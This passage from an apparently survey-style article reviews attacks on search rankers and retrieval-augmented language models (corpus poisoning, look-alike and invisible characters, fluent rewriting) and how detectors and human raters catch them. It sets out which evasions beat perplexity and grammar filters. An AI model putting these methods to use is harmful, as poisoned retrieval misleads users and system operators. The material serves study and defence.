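Attackers evidently could write clean text without losing effectiveness. In this comparison, the three attacks with the worst grammar overall were also the three least effective. Brittle-BERT did much better in the EMPRA study, where it could be refined on a close copy of the target ranker, so the size of the gap in effectiveness depends on what the attacker knows.

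CRAFT's documents also had spamicity scores close to those of the originals. The spamicity detector flagged EMPRA and *Attack-in-the-Chain* more often because they insert more query-related text. An operator can still catch some fluent attacks by their keywords, but apparently not CRAFT.

Perplexity may still help detect manipulation when the attacker promotes a document that has little to do with the query. In the sentences collected for CRAFT's training, perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 42.4 for documents that started at ranks 51–100, but from 51.4 to 67.4 for documents from the bottom of the list. A sentence about the query is harder to predict when the text around it is about something else. The acceptability score for the bottom group stayed at 0.72, since each sentence was still good English.

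A text can also have fairly low perplexity without making sense. Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, generated planted documents that were meant to be useless to readers. Their average perplexity across six datasets was between 159 and 522, while an older method that swaps tokens one by one produced averages from about 6,000 to 59,000. These numbers aren't comparable with those above, because the team used a newer language model than GPT-2. On a collection of short questions from the website Quora, a perplexity filter did poorly at distinguishing the new documents from genuine top results. Short texts are hard for such a filter to judge anyway, because with only a dozen words to average over, one rare name can make a genuine question look suspicious.

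These results support using grammar checks against clumsy attacks such as PRADA and Brittle-BERT, but they don't show that a document with clean grammar can be trusted. An attacker with a current language model can match the grammar of the average web page, and GPT-4 surpassed it.

### Asking about purpose instead of fluency

A detector could instead rely on a text's purpose. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on product descriptions and other items that language models rank for users. It compared 15 ways of editing an item's description to raise its rank, using 729 items.

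Some of the edits added a string of tokens that an optimiser had computed from the ranking model's weights. Perplexity filters were designed to catch such strings, but the strings were the weakest attacks in the comparison. On a scale where 1 means a move from last place to first, they gained 0.013 to 0.031, while the six best rewriting styles gained 0.079 to 0.125 without access to the ranker. The optimised strings performed poorly in part because the attacker didn't know the exact instructions given to the ranking model, as would usually be the case in practice.

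Nimase and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. For every method that worked well, the judge gave higher scores to edited descriptions than to originals. But when the threshold was set to flag 6% of the originals, several strong rewriting styles kept most of their gain, as did a search method that tested edits on the ranker itself. A list of promotional words and phrases, which also flagged 6% of the originals, caught different edits than the judge did, so the two work better together than either alone.

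The distinction the judge has to make is also not always clear. One of the rewriting styles adds statistics to a description, which a seller might do to help buyers, to rank higher, or both. If the statistics are true, it is hard to say why a filter should reject the description.

### Learners, dialects and scanned pages

None of these studies reports false alarms separately for second-language writers, dialect speakers or scanned documents. In two of the studies, acceptability classifiers flagged 22% to 26% of untouched web passages overall, and the rates for these groups are probably higher. Acceptability models are trained to reject errors such as a missing article or a wrong verb ending, and sentences in Nigerian Pidgin follow a grammar that differs from the standard English in the training data.

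Scanning errors are a particular problem for perplexity filters because they break ordinary words into improbable pieces. Suppose a clean 60-token passage has a perplexity of 36, below the benchmark's threshold of 44. If scanning errors make three of the tokens a hundred times less likely, the perplexity rises to about 45, and the filter discards the passage.

Such a filter would further disadvantage these writers, since misspelled or nonstandard text can already be harder for a search engine to match. It would also wrongly encourage them to run their pages through a language model before publishing. That would get honest writers past the filter, but it would also work for attackers.

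An operator could reduce the harm by comparing a page with its earlier versions. A learner's page has errors from the start, while a sudden rise in errors or perplexity after an edit is more suspicious. *GEO-Bench* similarly divides the perplexity of an edited description by that of the original. The comparison requires an earlier copy, so it can't help with newly planted pages.

### Encoding changes and the detector's tokenizer

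The detection studies above didn't test look-alike letters or invisible characters. Whether a detector could detect them depends first on its tokenizer. BERT's tokenizer removes zero-width spaces, so a BERT classifier can't detect them, even when they change the ranking in a retriever that keeps them. GPT-2 and RoBERTa have byte-level tokenizers, so they receive the characters.

A perplexity filter can miss look-alike characters even when it receives them. One disguised drug name adds only a few improbable tokens to a passage, and averaging over the whole passage dilutes their effect, as it does with a wrong verb form. Disguising many words this way would probably raise the perplexity enough for the filter to flag the passage.

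Heavy use of a single invisible character, as on some pages of the Bad Search Wiki, could lower a page's perplexity instead of raising it. A language model may soon learn to expect a zero-width space after every letter. If it gives each letter a probability of 0.2 and each zero-width space 0.98, the perplexity is (1/(0.2 × 0.98))^(1/2), or about 2.3. A filter that discards only text with a perplexity above 44 would keep the page. These probabilities are invented, and no published test seems to have measured the real ones, but an operator who relies on perplexity should also check texts with unusually low values.

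A pattern match for suspicious code points finds zero-width spaces however many there are, and it doesn't penalise bad grammar. It has to run before normalisation, which removes the characters it looks for. If the operator records any matches and then cleans the text, the page gets its ordinary rank, and the operator still knows that someone may have tampered with it.

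## What human readers notice

Most of these attacks work only if people can read the altered text, and usually it must also look ordinary to them. Papers often call such text "imperceptible" without separating whether readers can see the change, whether it slows or alters their understanding, and whether it makes them suspect tampering. Someone who sees "recieve" still understands the word and probably blames a careless writer. A badly chosen synonym that reads smoothly can change the meaning of a sentence without anyone noticing.

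### Invisible in one program, visible in another

Invisible characters should be the simplest case, because readers can't notice what a program doesn't display. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested which of them stay hidden. They wanted to mark documents invisibly so that an author could later check whether someone had trained a language model on them.

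Of the 235 characters that Unicode classifies as control or format characters, 130 (55%) neither showed a symbol nor disturbed the layout in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. Some of these may still show up as symbols or gaps in certain browsers and text editors.

One of the rejected characters was the right-to-left override, a bidirectional control that visibly reverses text when used alone. A reordering attack cancels the reversal by storing the letters backwards, so a character that fails the display test can still be useful to an attacker. Deletion characters are harder to hide on the web, since they left visible traces in most browsers in the search-engine experiments.

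The file format also affects whether the characters stay hidden and intact. When Li and colleagues put the 130 characters into a PDF, only 20 stayed invisible and extractable in the font DejaVu Sans, and only two in Helvetica. When they copied text out of the PDF, all 20 characters survived in Gmail's viewer, 19 in Chrome, six in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. They could recover all 130 from text on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn.

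The drug campaign depends on people copying an altered name. If the campaigner alters it with invisible characters, a web page or social media post will preserve them far more reliably than a PDF leaflet. A reader who copied the name from a PDF in Firefox would probably paste the ordinary name and get the ordinary results.

### Reading look-alike letters

Homoglyphs are visible, so how readers react to one depends on how closely it resembles the character it replaces. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to alter problems so that language models would misread them but people would not. One look-alike for the digit 7 looked quite different from an ordinary 7, while another was easy for people to read but most popular models failed to recognise it.

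In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) had 150 annotators judge the legibility of altered words. A program replaced some letters in common English words with similar-looking characters, chosen from 12,287 candidates. The annotators saw two altered versions of a word side by side, without the original, and said which was more legible, or that both or neither were legible.

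For the test words, three people judged each pair. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of the pairs, and at least two agreed for 92.7%, which is high agreement for a question with four possible answers.

About two thirds of the disguised words in the final data counted as legible. This doesn't mean that people can read two thirds of disguised words in general, because the researchers deliberately made later rounds harder. They also counted a version as legible when an annotator preferred it to another, and left the other out, which favours legible words.

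Limiting the number of changed letters is a poor way to keep text legible. Seth and colleagues tried to predict legibility from the number of letters replaced and how far each replacement was from the original. The predictions matched the researchers' own judgements only 56.7% of the time. Changing one or two letters may make a short word unreadable, while a longer word may stay readable after many changes.

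Being legible is also a much lower standard than going unnoticed. A word with half its letters taken from other scripts can be easy to read but obviously strange, whereas a Cyrillic о among Latin letters is often impossible to spot. The annotators weren't asked whether the words looked strange. They also saw each word on its own, and a surrounding sentence would probably have helped them guess the harder ones.

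It is unclear whether look-alikes slow people down. The annotators usually judged 20 pairs in 30 to 45 seconds, or about two seconds per pair, but they judged no undisguised words for comparison.

### A survey of altered reviews

The largest of these studies of altered wording is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They ran nine word-replacement attacks on short reviews of films and businesses to make a classifier mistake a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse. They left out attacks on single characters, which they considered easy for people to detect.

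Each of the 378 participants read five altered and five original reviews in random order. The instructions explained that a program may have replaced some words. For each review, participants said whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Measure | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
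| Suspected of computer alteration | 21.43% | 60.33% |
| Judged correctly as positive or negative | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants misjudged 28.14% of the altered reviews, but they also misjudged 11.22% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. People correctly judged 87.5% of the reviews altered by an attack called IGA, almost the same as for originals, but only 55.4% for two others, BAE and CLARE, which is little better than guessing.

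BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. This may be why their substitutions can change the meaning, since "dull" fits a film review as well as "gripping" does. Participants judged that CLARE introduced the fewest grammatical errors of the nine attacks, so good grammar evidently doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved.

People were better at sensing that something was wrong than at finding it. In the reviews they suspected, participants identified 45.28% of the altered words. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them exactly how many words had changed, they identified 52.38%.

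### Do grammatical errors arouse suspicion?

In another part of the survey, participants saw altered reviews beside the originals. They said 40.6% of the altered versions contained new grammatical errors, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. People may count an odd choice of word as bad grammar, which a checker with fixed rules would miss. An attacker who relies on a grammar checker could therefore overestimate how natural the text looks.

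Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey appear to have been more likely to suspect that a computer had altered a review when they found it ungrammatical. Among the altered reviews, they suspected 73.0% of those they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead concluded that grammar had no positive link with perceived naturalness, writing that participants reported errors more often in reviews they thought were original (73.0%) than in those they thought a computer had altered (44.6%). They appear to have misread their table. The survey asked whether a text "respects" the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that the participant saw no errors.

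The figures for individual attacks support this reading. When participants saw CLARE's reviews alone, they supposedly found errors in 53.8%, the highest share for any attack, yet CLARE had the lowest share of new errors in the side-by-side comparison, 16.4%. BERTAttack had the lowest share in the first test, 23.7%, and the highest in the second, 55.4%. Across all nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation of −0.91. Both tests measure errors, so the correlation should not be strongly negative, but it would be if the team had swapped "yes" and "no" in the first test.

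If that is what happened, the survey shows that errors make readers suspicious. The 38.9% reported as the share of altered reviews with errors would instead be the share that participants found grammatical, and the other figures imply that they saw errors in roughly 44%. The side-by-side result of 40.6% would not change, because that question was directly about new errors. The team has published the participants' answers, so anyone could check this.

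Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran the grammar checker LanguageTool on the output of two attacks that replace words with synonyms. They found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors, more than twice the figure in the later survey. Length may explain some of the difference, since the survey used reviews of at most 50 words and longer reviews leave more room for errors.

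Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The attacks scored 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. When they made one attack follow stricter rules on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some small changes still worked. In one review, replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films" changed the classifier's output from negative to positive.

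People also find it hard to replace single words without spoiling a text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier this way while keeping each review's meaning and grammar intact. They succeeded for about half of the reviews. When other people judged the results, only 58% of the successful reviews still expressed the original opinion, compared with 93% for TextFooler, one of the automatic attacks. In most comparisons, judges rated the crowdworkers' versions no more natural than the programs'.

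All three studies attacked text classifiers, not rankers. Readers react to a clumsy sentence the same way whichever model the attacker targeted, but an attacker who wants a better rank will change different words, so the percentages may be quite different for ranking attacks.

### Human ratings of ranking attacks

Studies of ranking attacks usually include a small test with human raters. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) introduces RL-MARA, which combines changes to words, phrases and sentences. Its training rewards it for improving the document's score and for producing text that ChatGPT rates as natural. Five annotators judged whether 32 documents from each attack had been tampered with.

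The annotators flagged 13% of RL-MARA's documents and 10% of the originals. If every annotator judged every document, the difference is about five judgements out of 160. When RL-MARA had no reward for natural text, they flagged 42% of its documents, so ChatGPT's ratings seem to have guided the attack towards changes that people also accept.

For EMPRA, the attack that shifts sentence embeddings, two annotators rated 32 documents per attack. They thought that half of the untouched documents looked manipulated, but only 41% of EMPRA's. With at most 64 judgements for each group, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The annotators also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.50 depending on the attack, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement.

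Qian (2026) ran a larger test in *SilentRetrieval*. The attack rewrites parts of a relevant document while keeping its perplexity low, then adds a fluent sentence containing a false answer. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated how suspicious 600 documents looked, with 150 documents of each of four kinds. A document counted as flagged if its combined rating was at least 4 out of 5.

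The annotators flagged 22 of the SilentRetrieval documents (14.7%) and 11 of the genuine ones (7.3%). Qian reports that this difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064) and rightly adds that the test doesn't prove that the documents are indistinguishable. The true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 14 percentage points. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 280 documents of each kind.

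Qian also asked three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia whether passages would survive a first review there. They thought 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages would, compared with 12% for an older attack that swaps tokens without regard for fluency. The test included no genuine passages, so it doesn't show whether those would have done better than 78%.

### Looking for tampering and looking for an answer

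All of these raters knew that some texts might be altered, or at least had to rate how suspicious each one looked. This probably makes people more alert than usual. It also makes them suspicious of unaltered texts. Raters flagged 21% of the originals in the survey of reviews, 10% in the RL-MARA test and 50% in the EMPRA test.

Search engine users have a different task. They scan titles and short extracts, which may not include the altered sentence. If they do see an error, they may only conclude that the page is badly written and choose another result. The attacker then loses a visitor even though nobody has detected an attack. None of the studies above tested people in this situation.

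Users of an AI assistant may never see the altered document, because the language model uses it to write an answer in its own words. People who review documents before they enter the collection and users who open the cited source therefore have the best chance of noticing the changes.

### Measuring the gap

The gap between what people and models perceive can be measured with three numbers. The change in rank is

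ΔR = r(original) − r(altered)

where r is the document's position for a given query. It is positive for promotion and negative for hiding. The loss of understanding is

ΔC = C(original) − C(altered)

where C is the share of readers who answer a question about the text correctly. For detection, subtracting one flag rate from another is misleading when some raters are more suspicious than others. Psychologists use a measure that takes this into account:

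D = z(H) − z(F)

D = z(H) − z(F) measures how well readers can tell altered texts from originals. H is the share of altered texts that readers flag, F is the share of originals they flag, and z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. D is 0 if readers can't tell them apart, and about 2 if they flag 84% of altered texts and 16% of originals.

A perturbation exploits a wide gap if the rank changes a lot while D and ΔC stay near zero. Reporting the three numbers separately is better than combining them in a ratio, because dividing by D gives enormous values when D is close to zero.

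The next table gives D for the ranking studies, calculated from their published flag rates. It measures rank by the share of attacks that put a document in the top ten, since all three studies report it. PRADA replaces words and IDEM inserts sentences, as described in the section on detectors. Term spamming replaces part of a document with words from the query, and PoisonedRAG plants a text with a prepared false answer.

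| Study | Attack | Originals flagged | Altered texts flagged | D | Reached top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Term spamming | 10% | 94% | 2.8 | 79.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | PRADA | 10% | 47% | 1.2 | 60.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | IDEM | 10% | 21% | 0.5 | 79.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | RL-MARA | 10% | 13% | 0.2 | 85.8% |
| EMPRA study | PRADA | 50% | 58% | 0.2 | 3.5% |
| EMPRA study | Rewriting by GPT-4 | 50% | 36% | −0.4 | 65.0% |
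| EMPRA study | EMPRA | 50% | 41% | −0.2 | 95.6% |
| Qian | Token swapping | 7.3% | 83.3% | 2.4 | 72.3% |
| Qian | PoisonedRAG | 7.3% | 56.7% | 1.6 | 78.6% |
| Qian | SilentRetrieval | 7.3% | 14.7% | 0.4 | 84.6% |

Among the attacks listed for Liu and colleagues and for Qian, the one people found hardest to detect in each study also did best in the ranking. In the EMPRA study, annotators flagged GPT-4's documents slightly less often than EMPRA's, by about three judgements out of 64, but far fewer of GPT-4's documents reached the top ten. An attack can evidently be both effective and hard to notice. The top-ten figures are comparable only within a study, because the documents' starting positions differed between studies. PRADA's D is 1.2 in one study and 0.2 in the other. D already allows for general suspicion, so a difference this large is more likely due to different raters and small samples.

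The rows also combine ratings of a sample with ranking results for every document the researchers attacked. Some of the 32 documents in a sample may hardly have moved in the rankings, and those could be the ones that looked most natural. Publishing the ranks of the rated documents would easily fix this.

The classifier studies measured the effects on the model and on human readers with the same texts. Every altered review in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues had already changed the classifier's answer. For those reviews, D is about 1.1 and ΔC is about 17 percentage points, so the attacks also affected many readers. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* also collected human ratings of the reviews it used to test the classifier.

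Encoding attacks have been measured only for their effect on ranking, and the search-engine experiments had no human readers. The gap between the effect on ranking and the effect on readers should be widest for a zero-width space that a browser doesn't display, because D and ΔC ought to be zero. For small grammatical errors, the only ranking result comes from the backdoor, and nobody was asked to read the planted passages in that test.

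A suitable experiment would give people an ordinary search task without mentioning tampering. Half would see a results page with an altered document, and the other half would see the same page with the original. The researchers would record what people click, how long they read and whether they find the right answer. Only afterwards would they ask whether anything looked wrong.
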